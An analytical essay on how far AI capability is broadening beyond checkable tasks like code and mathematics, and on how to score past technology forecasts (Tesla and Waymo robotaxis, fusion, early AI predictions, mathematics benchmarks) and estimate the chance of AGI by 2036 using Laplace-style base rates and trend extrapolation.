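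AI agents have done worse at whole research projects than at the engineering within them. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

Models also have trouble judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better AI-safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The rerun suggests that months of progress elsewhere brought no clear improvement here. It doesn't prove that models got worse, because with 92 pairs, luck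 alone typically moves a score by about five points.

In METR's November update, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

None of the four measures covers housework in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence, a US robotics company, reported in April 2025 that a robot running its π0.5 model had tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. With training data from about 100 places, the robot did about as well in a new home as a version that had trained there. Using new homes was the right kind of test, and the result suggests that varied training data helps robots as well as language models. But the company chose the chores.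 A professional cleaner also has to decide what needs doing, work around the family and avoid breaking things every week, which is much harder.

### Do models do best where a program can check the answer?

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is vague or slow to appear, such as choosing a research direction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task.

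If easy checking is what matters, the models' results should follow it.

| Work | Result | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | 49 of 50 right | Yes |
| Mathematical proofs in Lean | Famous conjectures proved | Yes |
| Games without instructions | Up to 99.9% | Yes |
| Inventing a training method | 2% and 15% of the human gain | Yes, but slowly |
| Code that runs finished models for users | 25% success at OpenAI | Mostly |
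| Watching over training runs | 79% success at OpenAI | Partly |
| Tax work | At most 10.8% of attempts pass | Partly |
| Designing tests of AI | None useful to METR | No |
| Judging safety proposals | Close to guessing in November | No |

The top and bottom rows fit the pattern, but the middle rows don't. A program can measure whether a new training method works, yet the models got only a small part of the way to developing one. Engineers can test the code that serves a model to users by running it, yet OpenAI's agents succeeded less often at writing that code than at monitoring training runs, even though monitoring seems to require more judgement. The coding tasks may have been longer, but if so, being easy to check didn't make up for the extra length.

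Some of the exceptions arise because attempts are slow or expensive to check. A model in training can attempt millions of short calculations and learn from each one, but it can't do the same with new training methods, because each takes hours of expensive computing to test. Robots learning housework have a similar problem, since each attempt takes several minutes and may break something.

It also matters whether the model or a person turns the problem into a definite question. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in the work, after choosing a theory and asking something worthwhile about it. In their experience, current agents dwell on details that people find uninteresting and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard. They say they can't quantify this and that other researchers may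 have found otherwise. The tax results fit their description, because an accountant's job includes noticing questions the client didn't ask.

METR compared two ways of scoring agents on the same kind of software work. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic tests. A program can pass its tests and still be badly organised or lack documentation. The gap therefore appears within programming, where models have had the most practice, as well as between fields like mathematics and fields like management.

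*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence that skill does transfer. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks, in which the model designed experiments, had a fixed coding agent run them, and drew the conclusions. Each result was compared with the best attempt at that task among 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used the experiments' compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and on that trend they would have matched the best human attempts around June 2026.

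Models barely beat guessing in *TASTE*, yet in *TasteVal* they beat experts at choosing experiments, which seems to require the sort of judgement that models are supposed to lack. The most likely reason is that in *TasteVal* the model gets the result of each experiment before it chooses the next, so it can correct a bad idea. In *TASTE* it has to choose between two proposals without feedback, and the right answer is an expert opinion that other experts would share only about three-quarters of the time.

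On this evidence, practice on checkable tasks has carried over to some open-ended work where the model sees results as it goes, but there is little sign yet that it has improved one-off judgements of what is worth doing. *TasteVal* and OpenAI's figures for real research tasks contradict the strict version of the checking theory, in which models improve only where a program can mark the answer. The weaker claim, that models improve first and fastest on such tasks, still fits most of what we know.

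### Signs that breadth is growing

A developer can make a model look broader by training it on one task after another, so the best evidence of growing breadth comes from tasks that nobody prepared the model for.

Models' scores on the day a new test is released are therefore more informative than scores a year later. When ARC-AGI-3 was released, every leading model scored below 1%, and only a later generation mastered it. If models already on sale did well on the next test of unfamiliar skills as soon as it was released, training for that test could not explain their scores.

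The weakest fields deserve more attention than the average. Suppose a model can do 40-hour tasks in software but only 24-minute tasks in another field, a hundredfold gap. If a year later it can do 400-hour and 4-hour tasks, both horizons have grown tenfold and the gap is unchanged. If it can do 80-hour and 8-hour tasks instead, the gap has shrunk to tenfold. Only the second result fits the claim that AI can do a day's work in any field, because the first leaves the weaker field at half a day.

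A fixed list of tasks makes it harder to report only improvements. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. These ratings are one group's opinions, and Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt. Still, rising ratings across the whole list, including the tasks without a benchmark, would be better evidence of broad capability than another record in mathematics.

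The most direct test, which only a developer could run, would be to take two copies of a model, give one extra training in mathematics and code, and have both do open-ended work in unrelated fields. Experts would mark the work without knowing which copy produced it. If the copy with extra training produced better plans for a museum exhibition or a company's hiring, the improvement could only have come from transfer.

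People who use AI at work can track how much effort each new field takes, as with Waymo's new cities. Suppose a company spends a year collecting examples and hiring accountants to mark answers before a model can do tax work reliably. If it then needs another year for insurance claims, it has two narrow deployments. If insurance claims take only a month, and the next field takes a week, the model is becoming more general.

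## What the record of past forecasts shows

Even if AI is getting broader, a forecast with a deadline is right only if AI gets broad enough in time. People have predicted dates for driverless cars since the 1930s, and for fusion and AI since the 1950s. Enough of those dates have passed to show how such predictions go wrong, so the seventh step is to score past forecasts.

### How to score an old forecast

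Judging a past forecast requires its original wording, because forecasts change as people repeat them. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. This became one of the most famous failed predictions in the field, but Minsky denied having said it. In 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", which was also too optimistic, but by decades less.

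Narrow and general claims need separate scores, even when the same person makes both. Someone who predicted driverless taxis in one city by 2020 and driverless cars everywhere by 2025 was right about the taxis but wrong about the wider rollout.

Forecasts that people later withdrew should count too, with their original dates. If a company drops its 2021 target in 2019 and nobody scores it, the record is left with mainly the targets that were going well. Leaving out events that still haven't happened causes a similar bias. Suppose ten people each predicted that something would happen within ten years, and twenty years later six of the ten things have happened, on average two years late. That average excludes the other four forecasts, which will be off by at least ten years.

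A forecast may also depend on a condition, such as funding. If the condition isn't met, it's fair to count the forecast as neither right nor wrong, just as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a match is cancelled. But it's worth checking whether the event would have happened if the condition had been met.

The hardest part of judging past forecasts is getting a fair sample. It is better to use a complete list fixed before the results came in, such as every question in a survey, because a collection of famous failures shows only that failures happen. Even a complete list leaves out forecasts that people considered but decided not to make. In 2018 Brooks almost predicted that Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200. He wisely left it out because he knew nothing about the subject, but the omission also kept a bad miss out of his published record.

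### Executives and driverless cars

Brooks's best-known list consists of forecasts by industry leaders, which he copied from a website about driverless cars in 2017 and has checked ever since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) counted 23 forecasts, 17 of them due, and found that none had come true or was close. His January 2026 scorecard has a different total, 20 forecasts with 18 due, but still no successes.

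None of the eighteen forecasts came true, which is good evidence that the industry was badly wrong around 2017. They are weaker evidence about forecasts of this kind in general, because rival executives made them within a few years of each other, about the same technology, while competing for the same investors. If the forecasts had been independent, zero successes would suggest that such forecasts come true less than about 15% of the time, but the list is closer to one observation than to eighteen.

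The zero also depends slightly on how strictly Brooks defined "driverless". He didn't count Waymo's early service near Phoenix, because staff watched the cars remotely, rescue drivers sometimes took over, and it gave very few rides. A more lenient judge might give some forecaster partial credit for that service, but Audi's forecast of a fully autonomous car in 2017 would still count as a miss.

The industry had been wrong before. Brooks cites Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, which traces General Motors' promises of autonomous cars back to the 1939 World's Fair, where the company said they would arrive by 1960. General Motors promised them again at the 1964 fair. In 2010, the company and a Chinese partner promised them by 2030, a date that hasn't passed yet.

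Elon Musk has made enough promises about Tesla with specific deadlines to form a useful record on their own. The table lists a selection, including some he kept.

| Date | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised taxi service in Austin in June | Opened on 22 June with an employee in the front passenger seat |
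| June 2025 | A new car drives itself from the factory to its buyer by 28 June | Done, over about 15 miles |
| July 2025 | Driverless taxis for about half the US population by the end of the year | Missed by a wide margin |
| January 2026 | Production of the Cybercab starts in April | Started, very slowly |
| January 2026 | Driverless cars in a quarter to a half of the United States by the end of the year | Eight metropolitan areas in two states by late November |

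The forecast of a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 is the easiest to check. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat every one on the road at that date, and there were none. Almost six years later, Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* gives an outside count of just over 1,300.

The promises that Musk kept, or nearly kept, were about single events a few weeks or months ahead. His promises about scale or about driving in general failed, usually by years. Some delays were shorter, though. Tesla had planned to reach six more cities by the end of 2025 and, as Brooks points out, was operating in none of them by then. But it opened in Dallas and Houston the following April and in Miami in July. Someone scoring the plan in January 2026 would have counted those three cities as complete failures, when they turned out to be delays of about half a year.

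Musk often adds that regulators have to approve. But Texas restricts driverless cars less than most states do, and Tesla still kept an employee in its Austin taxis for about seven months, so the law there can't explain the delay. Some of these statements may not have been forecasts at all. When investors sued over them, Tesla's lawyers argued successfully that they were "corporate puffery", vague optimism that nobody should rely on, and a judge dismissed the case in 2024.

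### Waymo's million rides

A company with a much better record can also miss its forecast, in Waymo's case by exceeding it. Brooks noted in January 2026 that Waymo had opened in both of the cities it promised for 2025, and he thought it had a good chance of opening in the five it promised for 2026. It opened in all five and several more.

Waymo's ride target has gone worse. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was "on a path to" a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Two months later, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Bloomberg Television without that hedge that the company would pass a million paid weekly rides in the US by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal (2026).

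The forecast looked reasonable at first, because weekly rides had grown from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in less than two years, as Oh reported in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. Then growth slowed. On 3 December, Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) still put the figure at "more than 500,000". Unless the real number is far higher, rides would have to almost double in four weeks for the forecast to come true.

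California's records explain part of the shortfall in rides. Hubbard calculates that weekly rides there fell from about 330,000 in April to 288,000 in July and August, while the freeway service was suspended or only just returning. They reached a record in September, but that was only 8% above April. So a construction-zone problem probably delayed Waymo's growth by months, and anyone extending the curve in February could not have accounted for it. The number of cities tripled, exceeding its target in the same year that rides missed theirs.

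### A sceptic's own record

Brooks's own forecasts were sometimes too pessimistic. Driverless taxis arrived in San Francisco about eight years before he expected, at least on the looser reading of his words. He also did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. The rocket had flown 46 times when he wrote in 2018 and 582 times by January 2026, which he calculates as growth of 38% a year.

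Most of his other errors were too optimistic, which surprised people who thought of him as a pessimist. In 2018 he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, which enthusiasts called far too gloomy. The share reached 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers were hurrying to use a tax credit before it ended, and was under 8.5% for the year up to then. He also expected companies to have released, by 2025, a conversational agent with long-term memory that didn't fall into repetitive patterns, and he says he was too optimistic about that as well.

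Two of his forecasts were wrong because companies chose to build something else, which can delay a technology even when it isn't too difficult. He thought that cars would first drive themselves in special freeway lanes and park themselves in garages closed to people. Both still seem feasible to him, but the companies wanted cars that could go anywhere, so hardly anyone worked on the easier versions.

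Brooks got one forecast right that could have proved too early or too late. He wrote that AI's "next big thing" after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published the key idea. Language models fit that description, although they are a form of deep learning. He admits he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the thing would be.

### How far away fusion has been

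In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. How far off he was depends on what he meant. The JET fusion experiment first released more than a megawatt from deuterium and tritium in 1991, 16 years after his deadline. If he meant a useful source of power, the forecast still has not come true 51 years after the deadline.

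The plasma physicist Peter Turchi remembers forecasts of fusion power slipping faster than in the joke that it is always 30 years away. In *Fusion power's future* (2022), he writes that when the research programmes were 10 years old the reactor was said to be 10 years away, when they were 20 it was 20 years away, and so on. This is his memory of sixty years of briefings, and the written record only partly agrees with it.

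Takeda (2023) reviewed researchers' published estimates of when fusion would be ready. The expected wait grew from 1985 until the 2000s and then shrank. It peaked at 29.2 years for a demonstration, in 2006, and at 53 years for commercial fusion, in 2001.

Takeda told Gizmodo that the review covered 45 publications from 1985 to 2022, and that the estimated wait for fusion had fallen from 28.3 years two decades ago to 17.8 years now. That is progress, but if the original expectations had been right, the wait would have fallen by 20 years instead of 10.5.

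In an industry survey from the early 2020s, three out of four fusion companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. But the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) rejects the idea that recent breakthroughs put commercial fusion within 10 to 20 years.

### Did the money never come?

Fusion researchers usually answer the joke by saying that they gave dates for a programme that governments then refused to pay for. The best evidence for this is a plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA, 1976), which estimated that a demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars and could start between 1993 and 2005, depending on funding and progress. Its main scenario aimed for 1998.

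Congress wrote a similar goal, a demonstration plant by 2000, into a law that President Carter signed in October 1980. A few months later Ronald Reagan took office and declared the energy crisis over, and the government never carried out the law, according to Nuclear News (2002). *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* adds that after the TFTR tokamak, the US never built another major machine on the planned path.

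The 1976 plan called for the programme to spend $15 billion over the twenty years to 1998, or about $750 million a year. In 1995 a presidential panel considered a new goal, a demonstration reactor by about 2025, and called it reasonable if the money was available, the American Institute of Physics reported at the time. The government's plan asked for $366 million in the first year. Congress provided $244 million, which was worth only about $100 million in 1978 dollars, or about a seventh of the yearly spending in the 1976 plan.

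ERDA's 1976 dates for a fusion reactor shouldn't count as failed forecasts, because they depended on funding that ERDA never got. But this doesn't show that the money would have produced a reactor by 1998, since the plan also depended on discoveries that nobody had made yet. In the early 1980s, for example, experimenters learned that the plasma in a tokamak holds its heat less well the more strongly they heat it. They also unexpectedly found a less turbulent state that roughly doubles how long the plasma holds its heat. More money might have led to both discoveries sooner, but it couldn't have guaranteed the second.

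The defence is easier to test on projects that were funded. The National Ignition Facility cost about $3.5 billion, and its staff aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. Their simulations had overestimated how well the capsules would perform, and ignition took until December 2022. When ITER's partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. They have kept paying as the cost has grown several times over, but operation is now due in 2034.

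ITER's delays are largely due to how its members divide the manufacturing, so they are little evidence about plasma physics. But a forecast has to allow for bad management as well as bad luck with plasma. Lack of money probably explains much of fusion's delay in the United States, but the two big projects that had money were still ten and eighteen years late. Lack of money also doesn't excuse Bhabha's forecast, which had no condition attached. Private investors had put almost $10 billion into fusion companies by mid-2025, so the companies' target dates in the 2030s will be the best test yet of the claim that past forecasts failed for lack of money.

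### Early forecasts about AI

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made several predictions in a 1957 lecture. They said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The theorem forecast is harder to score because it depends on what counts as "important". In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. This year's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is certainly important. The forecast was therefore 29 years late if the Robbins proof counts and 59 years late if it doesn't.

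In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. No machine can yet do all of it, 41 years after the deadline. Simon had good reason to be impressed by the early programs, which proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles that people find difficult. He assumed the same methods would work for the rest of human work.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked that assumption the same year in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND. He wrote that by the field's standard of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be on the way to the moon. He argued that people rely on skills and a sense of what matters that they can't write down as rules, so rule-based programs would stall. They mostly did for the next few decades, and Dreyfus's general forecast was much more accurate than Simon's.

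Dreyfus was less accurate about specifics. He had mocked how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to an MIT program. He also doubted that computers could ever manage ordinary language, which they now handle well by learning from examples instead of following written rules. He was right that the methods of his day would not achieve this, but their limits were weak evidence about methods nobody had tried yet.

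*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, analyzes a wider set of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. A date in that range is soon enough to matter but far enough away that the forecaster is unlikely to be held to it.

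Their collection of published dates probably makes the whole field look more hopeful than it was, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who expect it in two centuries.

### What surveys of AI researchers can tell us

A survey avoids some of that problem by asking everyone in a group the same question. Katja Grace and colleagues have run three large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table gives the years by which each outcome had a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

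| Survey | Researchers who answered | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but they are inconsistent. All three surveys put the date for occupations decades after the date for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks. Many respondents may have been thinking about how slowly employers adopt things, although they were asked to consider only what was feasible.

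The dates also jump. Those for tasks barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Forecasters who react this strongly to one year's news were either far too slow to change their dates before or too quick afterwards, and the jump alone isn't enough to tell which.

Other surveys are about methods rather than dates. In a 2025 survey by AAAI, the main professional association for AI, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. That opinion may be right, but it will be difficult to score because it has no deadline and "current approaches" keep changing.

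### Mathematics arrived early

So far nearly all the dates have been too soon. On mathematics, careful forecasters made the opposite mistake, and they did it repeatedly.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict how well the best AI model would do on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

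In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, debated their forecasts and revised them. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students. The median answer was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among AI specialists.

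In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in its follow-up that year that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

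Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so, where the best answer is often that little will change. Expecting little change works badly for a quantity that is doubling. The specialists knew the field better but still expected too little progress. They answered just before ChatGPT came out, but the trend was already visible, because the MATH record had jumped to 50% by the time the tournament was under way.

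The institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the first results, from 2025, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened about a year later, in 2026. Most of those experts evidently expected it to take much longer, though the early date doesn't make a 60% forecast for 2040 wrong. Forecasters seem not to have adjusted enough, even after seeing AI beat their expectations at the Olympiad.

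### Longer lists of technology forecasts

People chose to argue about driving, fusion and AI, so it helps to look at broader lists of forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of judges decide which of them had happened in time.

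The judges counted fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as correct, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends in those fields, with chips becoming cheaper and better year after year. Kahn and Wiener had no such trend to extend for most of the other subjects on their list.

These 100 forecasts are a better sample than a list of famous mistakes, because they were all chosen before the outcomes were known. But they came from only two people in one optimistic decade, and the judges had to interpret some vague entries.

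Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared forecasts from many sources in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and numerical methods were more accurate than opinion. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but numerical methods gave better estimates of when. As in Albright's study, forecasts about computers were more accurate than most.

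They also found that forecasts were about as likely to predict an event too late as too early. But timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened, and the forecasts of those events were the better ones. The finding therefore seems to contradict the history of driverless cars but need not.

### Which kinds of claim came late

One way to compare such different forecasts is to divide the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed. An exactly right forecast gets 1. If the event hasn't happened yet, the ratio is only a minimum, and it rises every year.

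| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Machines that can do any human work (Simon, 1965) | 20 years | 61 so far | Over 3 |
| Controlled fusion, read loosely (Bhabha, 1955) | 20 years | 36 years | 1.8 |
| Tesla taxis with no supervisor on board (Musk, 2019) | Under 2 years | Almost 7 years | About 4 |
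| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops, read loosely (Brooks, 2018) | At least 14 years | 7 years | At most 0.5 |
| Olympiad gold medal (superforecasters, 2022) | 13 years | 3 years | 0.2 |

These six show the range and are not a random sample, so their average would mean nothing.

Forecasts have been too early for some narrow tasks as well as for general ones. Nobody who promised a machine that could do all work, or a car that could drive on all roads, has been right about the date. Chess is about as narrow and well defined as a task can be, yet success at it came thirty years later than forecast. Hinton was also too early about reading scans, which is only part of a radiologist's job.

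Whether a technology was already improving steadily seems to matter more. Simon and Newell had no chess program that could beat a decent amateur, and the first fusion forecasters had no machine that could hold a hot plasma for long. The tournament's forecasters had seen steady improvement but assumed it would soon level off. Falcon 9 was already flying and landing when SpaceX multiplied its launches. Albright's results on computing also fit this pattern. Waymo's forecast of a million rides doesn't, because the company extended a very steep curve by less than a year and still looks certain to fall short.

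The forecasters' motives could explain these errors as much as the technologies do. Most of the driving forecasts that proved too early came from people raising money for the technology, while the forecasters who expected progress in mathematics too late had nothing to sell and knew that someone would score their forecasts. Nearly all the advances that came sooner than forecast are also recent, and most are in AI. To separate these explanations, we would need dated forecasts about benchmarks from company founders and forecasts about whole industries from tournaments. These would have to span several decades and include the failures, and nobody seems to have collected them.

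This history can suggest whether a new forecast is too early or too late, but not by exactly how much. A company's predicted date for a machine that has never worked as a whole, or for one that must work everywhere, is probably too early. The actual wait has often been several times as long as predicted. An outsider's forecast of when AI will reach a certain score may well be too late if scores are already rising. Most claims about general AI involve both kinds of forecast, because they depend on scores that have been rising faster than expected and on work for which hardly any scores exist.

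## Three ways to estimate the chance by a deadline

The eighth step is to estimate how likely the event is by 2036, because knowing that forecasts of a certain kind usually give too early a date doesn't provide that number. There are three common methods. The first uses only how long people have tried and failed. The second extends a trend in something measurable, and the third multiplies the chances of the remaining steps. Each method uses evidence that the others ignore, so it helps to try all three before deciding how far to trust any of them.

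### How long people have been trying

A *base rate* is how often comparable things have happened in the past. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to calculate a probability even for something that has never happened, using only its record of failures.

Suppose each year of trying has the same chance of success, and we have no idea what that chance is, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. We can picture this as throwing balls at random onto a line one metre long. The first ball is a marker, and its distance in metres from the left end is the yearly chance of success. Each later ball represents a year of trying, which succeeds if the ball lands left of the marker.

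After n years of failure, the marker lies to the left of n other balls. Now throw m more balls, one for each year until the deadline. At least one of those years succeeds if the leftmost of all n + m + 1 balls is a new one. Every ball is equally likely to be the leftmost, whatever order the earlier ones landed in, so

chance of success within m years = m / (n + m + 1)

Fusion research has gone on for roughly 75 years without success, so the chance of success in the next ten is 10/86, or about 12%. The same reasoning gave the sixth hospital a one-in-six chance of being the worst.

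The answer depends heavily on when the counting starts. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. Counting from 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, gives 20%. Counting from 1800 gives 7%, and counting from 2000, around when Davidson estimates that computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, gives 43%.

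The unit of time can matter too. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want the chance of one in the next ten. One treats a decade as a single trial and gets 33%. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend m/(n + m), where n is the time without an event so far and m is the time until the deadline. This gives 50% here, whatever the unit. The choice of unit hardly matters when the record is long. For 75 years of failure and a ten-year deadline, counting in decades gives 10.5%, counting in years gives 11.6%, and m/(n + m) gives 11.8%.

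The rule's starting point is a more serious fault. Before anyone has tried anything, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Those odds would have been unreasonable for AI in 1956. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule therefore tends to overestimate the chance of things that have never happened. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version can have the same fault, especially when the record is short and there were good reasons from the start to expect a long wait.

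### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson's "semi-informative priors" replace that 50% with a judgement about how hard the project looked at the start. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/N, and the rest of Laplace's reasoning stays the same, the formula becomes

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice for N is 300, which gives a 16/379, or about 4%, chance of AGI by 2036, after 64 years of failure up to 2020 and with 16 years left. The chance is 9% if N is 100 and about 1% if N is 1,000.

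The failures contribute little to these low figures, because 64 of them lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. So someone who gives AGI a very small chance of arriving by 2036 can't justify that estimate by how long researchers have already tried. As Davidson points out, that person must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort, since AI has far more researchers and computers now than it had in 1960. Davidson therefore also counted fixed percentage increases in the total work done by researchers, or in the computing power behind the largest systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power doubled 30 times in a field's first 60 years and will double 20 times in the next ten. The formula m/(n + m) gives 10/(60 + 10), or 14%, if we count years, and 20/(30 + 20), or 40%,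 if we count doublings.

Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% based on calendar years, 8% based on researchers' work, and 15% based on computing power. A weighted mixture of these, with some weight on AGI being impossible, gives 8%. Other choices that Davidson finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

The standard objection is that anyone can dispute the comparison used to choose N. Davidson compared AGI with, among other things, ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. The 11 examples took a median of 75 years. A sceptic could reply that the list includes only successes, or that AGI is more like a hundred such projects than one, while an optimist could reply that few of those fields had a budget as large as AI's. Davidson calls all the arguments for a particular N fairly weak and accepts that reasonable people could differ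 by a factor of three or more. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless because AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" that anyone could assign a probability to.

That goes too far, because the method does narrow the range for someone who knows nothing else. People who choose values of N from 100 to 1,000 still get answers between 1% and 9% when they count in years. Even Davidson's most generous combination, which counts computing power from 2000, gives only 28%.

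Davidson describes the estimate as suitable for a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly figures for researchers and computing, plus the news that AGI hadn't arrived. But anyone who has seen what language models could do in 2020 and what they can do now has much better evidence, which the base rate leaves out.

### Extending a trend

A trend is safest to extend when people have measured the same thing in the same way for many years, and the trend has continued through several changes in the technology's methods. Whatever drives the trend must also be able to continue until the deadline. For example, test scores can't exceed 100%, and no company can double its spending every year for long.

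Even a good trend needs an error band, and Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide it should be for the cost of a technology. In their model, the cost changes by a steady percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks add up instead of cancelling out, so the forecast starts from the latest cost and becomes less certain the further ahead it looks:

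typical error = K × √(m + m²/n)

K is how much the yearly change usually varies, m is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second comes from not knowing the true trend exactly. Both K and the error are on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.7 means the forecast is off by a factor of about two.

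Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after falling by about 10% a year since 1980. Extending that trend by 17 years gives about $0.15 in 2030. The yearly changes in log price had a standard deviation (K) of 0.15 over 33 years (n), so the typical error in the forecast log price is 0.76. In practice, good and bad years tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond widen this error to about 1.03, or a factor of 2.8. That gives about a two-in-three chance that the 2030 price will be between $0.05 and $0.42, and about a 5% chance that it will be no lower than in 2013.

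The method was tested on past data for 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts starting from many different dates. Each forecast used only the six years of data before its starting date and extended up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted. At the longest range, real progress was slightly slower than forecast.

The 53 technologies were a biased sample, though, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose full records showed no clear improvement. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost had roughly doubled or tripled. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out, so the band is probably too narrow for a technology whose trend has just begun.

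Some forecasters plot cost against the total number of units produced instead of against time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two methods usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

The main risk is that the measured quantity may not be the one the claim is about. Solar panels account for only part of the price of solar electricity, and Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of an installation have fallen more slowly, so even a perfect forecast of panel prices could be a poor forecast of electricity bills.

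The same problem is worse in AI. If models can finish tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they will be able to finish tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. This forecast covers METR's tasks at METR's success rate. Applying it to accountants also requires assuming that accounting resembles those tasks and that clients will accept the same rate of failure.

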